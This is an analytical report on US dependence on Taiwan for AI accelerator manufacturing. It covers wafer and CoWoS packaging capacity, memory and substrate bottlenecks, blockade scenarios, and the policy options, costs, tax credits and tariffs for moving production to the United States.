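TSMC's first Arizona fab has made chips in volume since late 2024. By June 2025, the first batches for Apple, NVIDIA and AMD had already gone to Taiwan for packaging, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nd Arizona Fab Reportedly to Install 3nm Gear in 3Q26* (2025). In October 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Phoenix to celebrate the company's first AI chip made in the United States. Mickle points out in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* (New York Times investigation, February 2026) that Huang did not mention that the chip was unfinished. The first GB300 processors followed in July 2026 and also went to Taiwan for packaging.

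Some of the accelerators return to the United States after packaging. Saleem lists a Foxconn server plant in Houston and a Wistron assembly line in Dallas. The flights take about a day each way, while Epoch AI assumes that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. The round trip therefore adds little to the schedule, and in normal times a company has no strong commercial reason to avoid it. But all of the work would stop if Taiwan were cut off.

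In December, GeekRadar reported that TSMC had started early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona during 2026. TSMC has not said which chips the plant will handle or when. In 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that the plant would focus on SoIC, TSMC's method for stacking dies, which would leave CoWoS in Taiwan. Saleem expects the Arizona plants to use both methods. If the first plant does only stacking, accelerators will still have to go elsewhere to be joined to their memory.

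### Taiwan's share of wafers and packaging

Mickle puts Taiwan's share of the world's high-end chips at 90 percent. In January 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said 97 percent, which Mickle calls a slight overstatement of industry estimates. Another common figure, 92 percent, covers logic chips (processors rather than memory) made on processes of 10 nm or smaller. It is based on 2019 capacity data and is out of date, because TSMC's Phoenix fab now makes such chips too.

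These broad figures understate US dependence on Taiwan for accelerators. In April, TrendForce described TSMC as temporarily the single dominant supplier of 3 nm production, ahead of Samsung and Intel. All of TSMC's working 3 nm fabs are in Taiwan, so Taiwan makes nearly all of the processor dies for the newest accelerators.

According to 赵, in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, TSMC has packaging plants in Taoyuan, Hsinchu, Miaoli, Taichung, Tainan and Chiayi, and none in operation abroad, which puts Taiwan's share of TSMC's own CoWoS capacity at close to 100 percent. Having plants in six places protects customers against a fire or a local power failure, but not against a blockade of the island. Taiwan's share would be lower if it also included similar methods, such as Intel's EMIB in the United States and Amkor's packaging in South Korea.

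The size of that capacity is harder to pin down, because TSMC does not publish a monthly total. The numbers in circulation come from analysts and the trade press:

- The bank Mizuho raised its estimate for 2026, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026).
- Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, passes on market talk.
- AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) summarizes a Taiwanese report from September that looks ahead to 2028.

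| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 140,000 (previously 120,000) | Bank's forecast | TechNews |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | Press estimate | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market talk | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Press report of TSMC's plan | AsiaAI.FYI |

The estimates are roughly consistent. TrendForce forecasts growth of more than 60 percent by 2027, which would raise 130,000 wafers to more than 208,000. 赵 reports that TSMC plans growth of more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. Five years at 80 percent is about a 19-fold increase (1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9), so 200,000 wafers in 2027 would imply about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible for what was then a specialty product. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts and reporters may be talking to the same equipment makers.

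These figures are in wafers per month. If every interposer were the size of Blackwell's, 16 would fit on a wafer, and 130,000 wafers would give about 2 million packages a month at 98 percent yield. Rubin's interposers are larger and only 7 fit on a wafer, so the same capacity would give about 890,000. TSMC could therefore add a lot of capacity and still deliver fewer accelerators if it switched to larger interposers.

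TSMC is still building in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that one packaging plant in Chiayi has begun mass production, another is preparing to, and a second phase will add two more. The site's infrastructure should be complete by 2031. Equipment makers told 赵 that the first Chiayi lines will mainly package Apple's processors rather than AI accelerators.

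### What Arizona produces

TSMC says that its Arizona campus will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month, but gives no more exact figure or date. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* says that yields at the first fab are comparable to those in Taiwan. This suggests that the process can be transferred, but it does not show how many accelerator dies the fab makes.

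Apple, which has given the most specific number, says the Phoenix fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. GeekRadar cautions that one device may contain several chips and that the number does not show what share of Apple's supply comes from Arizona.

If the average Apple chip covers one square centimeter and a wafer yields 600 good ones, Apple would need about 167,000 wafers a year, or 14,000 a month. If the chips are half that size, it would need about half as many wafers. Either way, Apple probably takes a large part of the Arizona fab's output, so counting all of the fab's wafers as AI wafers would overestimate the supply of accelerator dies.

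### Memory, substrates and glass cloth

No plant in the United States yet makes HBM in volume. Most HBM comes from South Korean plants, which depend on Taiwan to some extent. In April 2024 SK Hynix announced that it would use a TSMC process for the bottom die in each stack of HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. These dies are small and easy to store, so SK Hynix could stockpile them against a disruption, but it could not replace TSMC quickly.

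Substrates come mostly from Japan and Taiwan. They contain T-glass, a glass cloth that expands very little when heated, which helps keep a large package flat. One Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of it. A blockade of Taiwan would stop Taiwanese companies from turning the cloth into substrates and shipping them, though Nittobo could still make the cloth. A disaster at Nittobo could stop accelerator production in both Taiwan and the United States.

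A new American packaging plant may be unable to get substrates, even if enough are made worldwide, because NVIDIA has already reserved them. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that NVIDIA is committing billions of dollars to six suppliers. The deals cover substrates, advanced packaging, testing and optical parts, with the extra supply due from 2027 through 2028.

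### The smallest of five capacities

Five main inputs limit how many accelerators a supply chain can complete: good processor dies, packaging, HBM, substrates and final testing. For each one, divide the monthly supply by the amount that one accelerator needs. The smallest result is the complete output:

N = min(D ÷ d, P ÷ p, H ÷ h, S ÷ s, T ÷ t)

The capital letters are the monthly supplies of the five inputs, in the order above. The small letters are the amounts needed per accelerator.

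The following example is illustrative. Suppose that a fab makes 10,000 wafers a month, that each wafer holds 60 dies, and that 70 percent of the dies are good:

10,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 420,000 good dies

At two dies per accelerator, 420,000 dies are enough for 210,000 accelerators. If domestic packaging plants can handle only 50,000 accelerators, and nothing else limits output further, 24 percent can be finished in the United States (50,000 ÷ 210,000). The dies for the other 160,000 must be sent abroad for packaging or stored.

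Adding invented figures for the other inputs shows how the limit can move. The last column removes everything that comes from Taiwan:

| Input | Needed per accelerator | Monthly supply | Accelerators it allows | Without Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good dies | 2 | 420,000 | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| Packaging | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Substrates | 1 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
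| Final tests | 1 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 |

In normal times, packaging limits output to 50,000. Doubling the packaging plant would raise output only to 70,000, because final testing would then be the limit. If Taiwan were cut off, output would fall to 20,000 whether or not the plant had been doubled, since most of the testing in this example happens there. Money spent on more packaging would be wasted in that case without more testers as well.

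The number of parts used per accelerator should include scrap. If the packaging plant loses 20 percent of what it assembles, each good accelerator uses 2.5 dies and 10 HBM stacks, rather than 2 and 8. A new plant can therefore run short of HBM when an experienced plant with the same deliveries would not.

The answer also depends on which plants the calculation includes. If it includes only plants in the United States, the output of complete NVIDIA accelerators is zero, and it would stay at zero without domestic HBM even after a packaging plant opened. If it includes every plant outside Taiwan, Korean memory and Japanese substrates also count. The second calculation is better for judging dependence on Taiwan, because a blockade of Taiwan would not necessarily stop shipments from Korea or Japan. A war that spread to the wider region might stop them, and the first calculation would then be more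 accurate.

### What stops if shipments from Taiwan end

If all shipments from Taiwan suddenly stopped, data centers that already have their accelerators would keep running, since they need new chips only as occasional replacements. But they would stop growing, and buildings and power connections meant for new accelerators would stand idle.

Server plants in Texas would keep running until they ran out of finished packages. A plant that had 60,000 in stock and used 10,000 a week, for example, would stop after six weeks. It could stop sooner if another Taiwanese part ran out first, so the operator has to do the same calculation for every part on the board.

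The Phoenix fab could keep working longer because it would have wafers in progress, which take months to complete. But the finished dies would pile up with nowhere to go, and the fab would eventually need spare parts, materials or specialists that it normally gets from Taiwan. Korean memory makers would lose the packaging plants that use most of their HBM.

Replacing the packaging would take much longer than using up the stocks. Chen reports lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, and going from working tools to volume production takes perhaps another 12 to 18 months. The total of 19 to 27 months assumes that a suitable clean room is ready and the tools can be installed immediately. It may be optimistic, because some of the toolmakers are Taiwanese. The wait would be shorter if the cutoff came after Amkor's Arizona plant had opened and qualified its lines, since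 the plant could keep packaging chips with whatever memory, substrates and testing remained.

According to Mickle, a confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, found that many of the largest US technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months. That would leave a gap of more than a year. Stocks of accelerators are probably thinner than those of ordinary chips, because customers who have waited through a shortage tend to install them immediately.

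The cause of the stoppage would also affect how long it lasted. After a short blockade, plants could resume shipping finished packages. A long power failure could ruin wafers in progress, and a destroyed fab would take years to rebuild. In July, former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger warned that a disruption of Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry rejected this and defended the resilience of the supply chain, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry has an interest in reassuring customers, and Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so Gelsinger's concern seems reasonable however likely or unlikely such a disruption is.

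### What the loss estimates count

The 2022 report by the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that if Taiwan's chip factories went offline, US economic output would fall by 11 percent, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16 percent, or $2.8 trillion. The US economy was then about $23 trillion. It is now more than $30 trillion, so the same percentage would mean a loss of at least $3.3 trillion. The report predates the surge in demand for AI accelerators, so most of the loss it estimated must have come from products such as phones and cars.

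Bloomberg's economists estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would shrink world output by more than 8 percent and that the European Union would lose about $2 trillion in the first year, according to TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026). Germany would suffer most within the EU because its manufacturers depend on both Taiwanese chips and Chinese rare earths. Because these estimates cover all the effects of a war, they don't measure the value of Taiwan's chips alone.

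In September 2026 the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that losing Taiwan's supply chain would cost the United States $1.6 trillion, according to the Taiwanese news outlet SETN. Hudson was arguing against hasty tariffs on Taiwanese semiconductors, and a large estimate helps that argument, but its figure is still lower than McKinsey's. Averaging the two would not produce a better estimate, because they cover different losses in different years.

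None of these figures covers accelerators alone. For those, a planner can start with the number of units that could not be finished. In the example above, the 160,000 sets of dies a month without domestic packaging would cost about $144 million to make, at Epoch AI's $900 per set. The finished accelerators would sell for more than $30,000 each, or more than $4.8 billion a month. That total excludes the value of the computing customers would have done with them.

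### What could replace Taiwan

The quickest replacement is a stock of finished accelerators. For a buyer who needs 50,000 a month, a three-month reserve would cost $4.5 billion at $30,000 each, and it would lose value with every new generation. A stock of bare dies would cost far less, but the dies are useful only if a packaging line outside Taiwan can take them and matching memory and substrates are available. A reserve of dies therefore makes more sense after Amkor's plant opens than now.

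Intel has the best chance of packaging accelerators in the United States soon. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Intel is positioning its EMIB-T packaging for custom chips from customers such as Google and Amazon. This could protect future products, but it would not help with Blackwell dies already designed for CoWoS.

Replacing the wafers would be harder. TrendForce notes that companies finalize most chip designs one to three years in advance, so a customer could not send next month's order to Intel or Samsung even if both had spare capacity. Intel has advanced fabs in Arizona, and Samsung is building in Taylor, Texas, where Tesla became its first customer. Both could reduce US dependence on Taiwan over several years if more chip designers committed to them early. In an emergency, they would mainly help by continuing to make chips already designed for their processes.

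During a blockade of Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix could keep supplying HBM from South Korea, at least until they ran short of Taiwanese parts. Amkor's Korean plants could do some of the packaging. Other companies that have taken CoWoS overflow would help less, because SPIL does most of its work in Taiwan and UMC is based there, although UMC also has a fab in Singapore. Moving orders from TSMC to SPIL gives a customer more capacity but doesn't reduce its exposure to a blockade.

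Some AI work could also move to processors such as the RTX Pro 6000, which needs neither CoWoS nor HBM. These would be a reasonable substitute for running smaller models but a poor one for training the largest models, which requires fast memory and fast links between many processors.

Building plants in the United States may not lower Taiwan's share by much while Taiwan is also expanding. If an Arizona plant handled 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month, an assumed figure, that would be less than 8 percent of the 260,000 expected from TSMC in 2028. Similarly, for the chip industry as a whole, Mickle cites estimates from the trade association SEMI that the United States will spend $200 billion on semiconductor plants through 2030, which would raise its capacity by 50 percent. It would still have only about 10 percent of world production, about the same as in 2020.

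## Deciding how much production to move and who pays

American plants may still make only about 10 percent of the world's chips. Because accelerators are a small part of that total, a government that gave them priority could meet much more than 10 percent of the country's need for them. Taxpayers, accelerator buyers and shareholders of companies such as TSMC would share the extra cost, and how they split it would depend on policy.

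### Four ways to divide production

The most modest plan is to make chips entirely in the United States for critical needs, such as defense and intelligence. The government already has a program of this kind, Secure Enclave, which is meant to secure a domestic supply of advanced chips for the armed forces. Intel was awarded up to $3 billion under the program in September 2024. CSET's proposal to favor fabs with a packaging plant on the same site has a similar aim.

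This plan is attractive because it needs little capacity. Making 50,000 Rubin-sized accelerators a month in an emergency would take about 2,400 processor wafers and 7,300 interposer wafers a month, under the earlier assumptions (60 dies per wafer with 70 percent good, 7 interposers per wafer, and a packaging yield of 98 percent). The interposer wafers would use less than 6 percent of TSMC's estimated CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026.

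But the plant would also need about 400,000 HBM stacks a month. Military orders alone would leave it mostly idle in peacetime, so it would have to sell to commercial customers to stay busy and keep its staff in practice, while giving the government first claim on its output in an emergency.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed in September 2025 that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips Americans need, and in January 2026 he named a goal of moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. The best argument for moving a large share is that suppliers build where there is enough production to supply. A maker of substrates or chemicals has much more reason to build next to ten large plants than next to one small one.

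But half of the 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month expected from TSMC in 2028 would be 130,000, about as many as all of TSMC's lines can handle now. American plants could not reach that in two years, however much the government paid.

A third plan spreads production among allies. The State Department has supported this through a $500 million fund under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, part of which helps partner countries develop chip packaging and testing, and through Pax Silica, a 2025 initiative on AI supply chains with countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Allies already make the HBM and most of the substrates that American plants lack, and Amkor has packaging lines in South Korea. But a war over Taiwan might also disrupt shipping from Japan and South Korea. Washington is also straining these relationships. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports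 that US trade officials have called South Korea's manufacturing capacity excessive and proposed extra duties of up to 25 percent on Korean products.

The last plan is to leave most production in Taiwan and keep larger stocks. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, has made the best case for keeping production there. Cheng rejected the half-and-half split in October 2025 and called moving 40 percent "impossible" in February 2026, because the industry depends on a network of suppliers and engineers that took decades to grow. Cheng has an interest in saying so, but the shortage of substrates, testers and packaging equipment supports the argument. However, stocks run out, and building them now would mean holding back accelerators that customers are waiting for.

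A sensible policy for accelerators would combine these plans by building a complete production route of modest size in the United States, buying memory and substrates from allies, and holding stockpiles to cover the years before the American plants open.

### Does dependence protect Taiwan?

Moving production may also make Taiwan less safe, a loss that would appear in no company's accounts. Many people in Taiwan believe that the world's need for their chips helps keep them safe. The journalist Craig Addison popularized the term "silicon shield" for this idea in a 2001 book, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used it in a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

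Taiwan's chip industry is supposed to protect it as a "silicon shield" in two ways. China's leaders would hesitate to attack because a war would cut off chips that Chinese factories need. American leaders would be more willing to defend Taiwan because the United States needs its chips too. If the United States made its own chips, it would have less reason to defend Taiwan, and opposition politicians in Taiwan have accused their government of giving the shield away.

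There is little evidence that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from invasion. China has not invaded Taiwan, but it also did not invade in the decades before the industry existed. The American commitment to Taiwan is older than the industry too. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups toward Taiwan in 1996, when TSMC was still a minor company. Dependence on Taiwan has grown enormously since then, yet China has repeatedly held large military exercises around the island. The industry therefore does not prevent pressure short of war, and nobody can show whether it has prevented a war.

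The Chinese side of the argument is especially open to doubt. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though its economy relied on selling gas to Europe, so leaders sometimes accept heavy economic losses for a political goal. US export controls also stop Chinese companies from buying TSMC's best AI chips, which leaves China with less to lose. A Chinese leader who saw AI as a race might even see the damage to American data centers as a benefit.

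In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan strengthen the shield by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. The threat would remove any hope of capturing the fabs. But Taiwan would be promising to wreck its own economy, and China might not believe the threat, or might want the island regardless of the fabs.

Lutnick argues the reverse, that if nearly all the chips come from Taiwan, the United States may be unable to get the chips it needs to defend the island. That seems right for weapons and military computing, since a country that loses its chip supply on the first day of a war is less able to fight it. The argument is weaker for moving half of all production, because the armed forces need only a small fraction of the output.

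Even if the silicon shield is real, the plants now planned would barely weaken it, because Taiwan would keep most of TSMC's packaging capacity and American data centers would still depend on it. Supporters of the shield have more reason to worry about the 2030s. Apart from defense, concentrating production in Taiwan helps governments track AI chips, because fewer plants make them.

### What Taiwan lets its companies move

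TSMC and other Taiwanese companies need government approval for large investments abroad. A 2025 revision of the Industrial Innovation Act lets officials refuse approval on grounds such as national security or harm to the economy. In late 2025 officials described a rule known as N-2, which requires a manufacturing process used abroad to be two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan.

In July 2026, after TSMC pledged another $100 billion for Arizona, Taiwan's Cabinet repeated that the company's most advanced technology would remain in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan. The outlet's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026) reported the same day that Raymond Greene, the top US representative in Taipei, welcomed the pledge as a sign of confidence between the two sides.

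How much N-2 restricts TSMC depends on how officials count generations. When Arizona starts making 3 nm chips in 2027, Taiwan will be making 2 nm chips and A16, a more advanced version of the 2 nm process. Arizona will be two generations behind if officials count A16 as a separate generation. If they count it as a variant of 2 nm, Arizona will be only one behind and would need an exception. Officials have a strong incentive to choose the count that fits TSMC's schedule, since blocking a plant that the US president had celebrated would hurt Taiwan.

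The rule matters less for accelerators than it might seem, because they usually use a process a generation or so behind the newest, and CoWoS has been in production for more than a decade. *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (Han, 2026) reports that Taiwan's investment reviewers have approved money for TSMC's American subsidiary to build both a fab and an advanced packaging plant. The limit could matter more if accelerators moved to the newest processes as soon as these became available, because American plants would then always make the previous model.

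### What it costs to build in the United States

Estimates of how much more it costs to make chips in the United States than in Taiwan range from less than 10 percent to about 50 percent. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, gave the high figure in 2022, based on the company's long experience with an older plant near Portland, Oregon. *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2020) estimated that building a fab and running it for ten years cost about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan. It attributed 40 to 70 percent of the US cost gap with other countries to their more generous government support.

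More recent figures are lower. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost the company between 5 and 20 percent more. G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights put the extra cost of processing a wafer there below 10 percent. In June 2025 TrendForce reported that analysts expected TSMC to raise prices by 3 to 5 percent in general and possibly by more than 10 percent at its American fabs.

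These people are measuring different things. Chang was describing an old, small plant, Su was describing the price a customer pays, and Hutcheson was describing the cost of running a wafer through a modern fab. The figures below break down the cost of a Taiwanese wafer, set at 100, to show how much the answer can change depending on which costs are counted. They are illustrative, but they fit two public statements. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in 2023 that a fab building could cost four to five times as much to construct in the United States, and Hutcheson estimates that equipment makes up more than two-thirds of a wafer's cost and labor less than 2 percent.

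| Cost | Taiwan | Arizona | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of equipment | 68 | 68 | The same companies sell the same machines to both |
| Depreciation of the building | 5 | 20 | Construction costs four times as much |
| Labor | 2 | 4 | Pay is twice as high |
| Materials, power and the rest | 25 | 29 | Suppliers are farther away and deliver smaller amounts |
| Total | 100 | 121 | |

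Depreciation is the part of a purchase that a company counts as a cost each year. Companies usually spread the cost of a building over decades and the cost of chipmaking machines over about five years, so a very expensive building adds less to the cost of each wafer than you might expect from its price. In this example the full gap is 21 percent, but an analyst who left out the building would compare 101 with 95 and get about 6 percent.

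How full the fab is affects cost even more. At half capacity, equipment, building and labor would cost twice as much per wafer, raising the Arizona total from 121 to 213. Much of the high cost of a new American fab in its first years would therefore apply to a new fab anywhere. That cost falls as production grows, and again once the company has written off the machines.

Nobody has published a comparable split for advanced packaging. Packaging machines cost less than fab machines, so labor and materials are probably a larger share of the total and the percentage gap is probably wider. But the extra cost is small compared with the price of an accelerator. Epoch AI puts the production cost of a B200 at $6,400. After subtracting the memory, the processor dies and the expected losses from failed packages, about $1,600 remains for packaging and other parts. If all of that cost 50 percent more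 in the United States, it would add $800. Dies that cost 21 percent more would add another $190.

The added cost totals about $1,000 on a product that sells for more than $30,000. NVIDIA could absorb this or pass it on, and most customers would hardly notice. But a packaging company's revenue comes out of that $1,600, so the higher cost could wipe out its profit if customers refuse to pay more. This explains why packaging stayed in Asia even after the chips inside became so valuable.

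### Why Arizona can be profitable

TSMC's Arizona subsidiary lost more than NT$14 billion (about $440 million) in 2024, then made a profit of about NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and only about NT$41 million in the third. By July 2026 the first fab was contributing to the company's profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

These profits don't prove that the cost gap has gone, because a plant can cost more to run than its Taiwanese equivalent and still make money if customers pay more. Demand for TSMC's wafers is so strong that they do. Grants and tax credits can also lower the plant's recorded cost, and with it the yearly depreciation. Much of the research behind the process takes place in Taiwan, so the subsidiary's profits depend partly on how TSMC divides research costs among its companies. Profits can also move sharply while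 one fab is running and others are getting ready to open, as they did between two quarters of 2025. TSMC's overall margins are more informative. Huang has said that overseas fabs will reduce the company's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later, so TSMC does not expect the gap to disappear.

### How large a risk would justify the cost

If each accelerator costs $1,000 more to make in the United States, making 50,000 a month there adds $600 million a year, which can be treated as an insurance premium. If shipments from Taiwan stopped for two years, roughly the time needed to replace the packaging elsewhere, US production would still supply 1.2 million accelerators that would otherwise not exist. At $30,000 each, minus $7,400 to make them, they would be worth about $27 billion. The premium pays for itself if the chance of such a stoppage is above about 2 percent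 a year ($600 million ÷ $27 billion).

A three-month reserve of 150,000 accelerators would cost about the same per accelerator protected. At $6,400 each, the reserve would tie up $960 million. Interest at 8 percent would be $77 million a year, or a little over $500 per accelerator. If the owner sold the oldest units first and replaced them, no unit in the reserve would ever be more than three months old. The owner could start a reserve immediately, but a two-year reserve is impractical while customers are buying everything NVIDIA can make.

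Both calculations are rough. They assume that memory and substrates keep arriving, and they leave out what customers would earn with the accelerators. Counting those earnings would make either kind of insurance more worthwhile, but NVIDIA can't capture all of them, and it would share the damage from a war with all its competitors. A company will therefore buy less of this insurance than the country needs, which is the best economic argument for public money.

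### The legal position in December 2026

The government can influence a company's decision by paying part of the cost of a plant or by taxing imports that compete with it. The table shows the status of these subsidies and tariffs in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status |
|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants | In force, with most of the $39 billion for manufacturing already committed |
| Investment tax credit | 35 percent, if construction begins by December 31, 2026; Congress has bills to extend it |
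| Section 232 chip tariff | 25 percent on a narrow group of chips since January 15, with data centers exempt; officials have threatened a wider tariff |
| US-Taiwan investment memorandum | Signed in January; US relief for car parts and wood products took effect in May, without terms for chips |
| US-Taiwan trade agreement | Signed in February; still pending in late May |

### CHIPS Act grants

A grant pays part of the construction cost directly. Under the CHIPS Act, the Commerce Department negotiates an award with each company and pays it in stages as the company reaches agreed milestones, so the company has to finance the work first. The department awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. That is about 2.5 percent of the $265 billion TSMC has since said it plans to spend in the United States.

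Awards for packaging were much smaller than the grants for fabs, but they address steps that the country lacks almost entirely. In December 2024 the Commerce Department awarded up to $407 million to Amkor for its Arizona plant and up to $458 million to SK Hynix for a packaging plant in Indiana that will assemble HBM. Through a separate research program, the department promised up to $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University to develop substrates.

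Grants can come with conditions on matters such as environmental review, and the government can try to change the terms later. In August 2025 the Trump administration used Intel's unpaid awards as part of the payment for roughly 10 percent of the company's shares. The main problem for a new project is that most of the grant money is gone, so a company that starts planning a plant now cannot count on receiving any.

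### The investment tax credit

The tax credit is worth far more. It reduces a company's tax bill by a percentage of what the company spends on a plant, and a company that owes less tax than the credit is worth can take the difference in cash. According to Thomson Reuters, the rate was 25 percent under the CHIPS Act, and a 2025 law raised it to 35 percent for property placed in service after 2025. Both fabs and packaging plants qualify.

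A leading-edge fab costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). If 90 percent of a $30 billion fab qualified, the credit would be $9.45 billion, more than TSMC's grant for its whole campus. If 90 percent of TSMC's $265 billion plan qualified at the full rate, taxpayers would contribute about $83 billion, more than twice the $39 billion grant program.

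The 2025 law left the deadline unchanged. The credit will not apply to property whose construction begins after December 31, 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*. To count as having begun construction, a company has to start significant physical work or spend at least 5 percent of the total cost, and then continue the project.

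The deadline gives companies a strong reason to start early. SK Hynix broke ground in Indiana in August, and TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, less than four weeks before the cutoff, though TSMC may have had other reasons for the date. TSMC has given no construction timetable for the plants it pledged in July, which include more packaging, and any that start after December may depend on an extension of the deadline.

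An extension has support from both parties. Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill on November 19 to extend the credit by five years, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Their states contain Samsung's and TSMC's main American plants. The leaders of the Senate Finance Committee, which has the bill, had promised in August to work for an extension. A House bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 6055* (2025), would also cover materials essential to chipmaking. That could matter a great deal for accelerators if it included substrates or the glass cloth used in them, because the United States has few suppliers of either.

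The industry group SEMI (2026) warned in July that billions of dollars of planned projects would be at risk if Congress missed the deadline. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants the credit extended to 2032. He argues that a tariff gives companies a reason to build in the United States, while the credit makes the investment affordable. He adds that companies need years to choose a site, get permits and build, so a long guarantee is worth more to them than a high rate for a short time.

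In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Michel (2026) argues instead that the credit is a hidden subsidy for data centers and that Congress should let it expire on schedule. This argument has some merit for TSMC, which made a record profit of about $22 billion in one quarter of 2026 and would probably build some of its American fabs without help. It is weaker for packaging companies and materials suppliers, which have thinner margins and less power to raise prices. If Congress wanted to spend less, it could cut the rate for leading-edge fabs and keep it for packaging, testing and substrates.

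### One packaging plant with and without the credit

A hypothetical packaging plant costs $4 billion, as much as SK Hynix's project in Indiana. It packages accelerators rather than HBM, 90 percent of the spending qualifies, and it can process 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month.

The credit is 35 percent of $3.6 billion, or $1.26 billion. The company must subtract the credit from the cost it depreciates for tax purposes, which raises its taxes by about $0.26 billion over time at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. The net benefit is about $1 billion.

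Suppose investors want to recover the cost of the plant over ten years with a 10 percent annual return. They would then need about 16.3 percent of the initial cost every year. With 7 Rubin-size packages per wafer and a yield of 98 percent, a plant running at full capacity would make about 1.65 million packages a year.

| | Without the credit | With the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of the plant | $4 billion | $3 billion |
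| Yearly capital cost | $650 million | $490 million |
| Per package, plant full | $395 | $298 |
| Per package, plant half full | $790 | $595 |

The credit saves almost $100 per package, which is trivial to a buyer paying $30,000 for an accelerator but could determine whether a packaging company makes a profit. A company that begins construction a few days after the deadline would lose the full $1 billion credit.

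Orders matter more than the credit, because a half-full plant with the credit has a higher cost per package than a full plant without it. TSMC's ten-year agreement with Amkor may therefore do as much as the government's money to make Amkor's plant viable, if it commits TSMC to enough volume.

### Tariffs on chips

A tariff favors domestic production by making imports more expensive. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president impose duties after the Commerce Department has investigated how imports affect national security, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* explains. President Trump used this power on January 14, 2026, to proclaim a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips and products that contain them (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative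 Products*, 2026).

The tariff covers accelerators but exempts most of those that Americans use. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exceptions, including research, startups, repairs and, most importantly, data centers in the United States. In practice, the tariff applies mainly to chips that pass through the country on their way to other countries. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the target as imports not intended for use in the United States.

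Hsiao (2026) found in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 and largely escaped the duty. At 25 percent, the duty on these imports would have been as much as $35.8 billion. The tariff therefore gives companies little reason to move production of accelerators for American data centers, even though the country depends on these chips most.

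Ending the exemption would create a strong incentive to move production. A 25 percent duty on a $30,000 accelerator is $7,500, more than seven times the estimated extra cost of making its dies and packaging it in the United States. But no American plant can package it yet, and until one opens, the tariff would only be a tax on data centers. Under a wider tariff, officials would also have to decide how much duty to charge on dies made in Phoenix and packaged in Taiwan.

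The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, estimated that a tariff on data center chips would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. It expects companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. Its members would pay much of the tariff, so the estimate may be high. Some of the money would also go to the Treasury, so it would not be lost to the economy. The association still seems right that the tariff would do harm, because a company can build a data center in another country much more quickly than anyone can build a packaging plant in Arizona.

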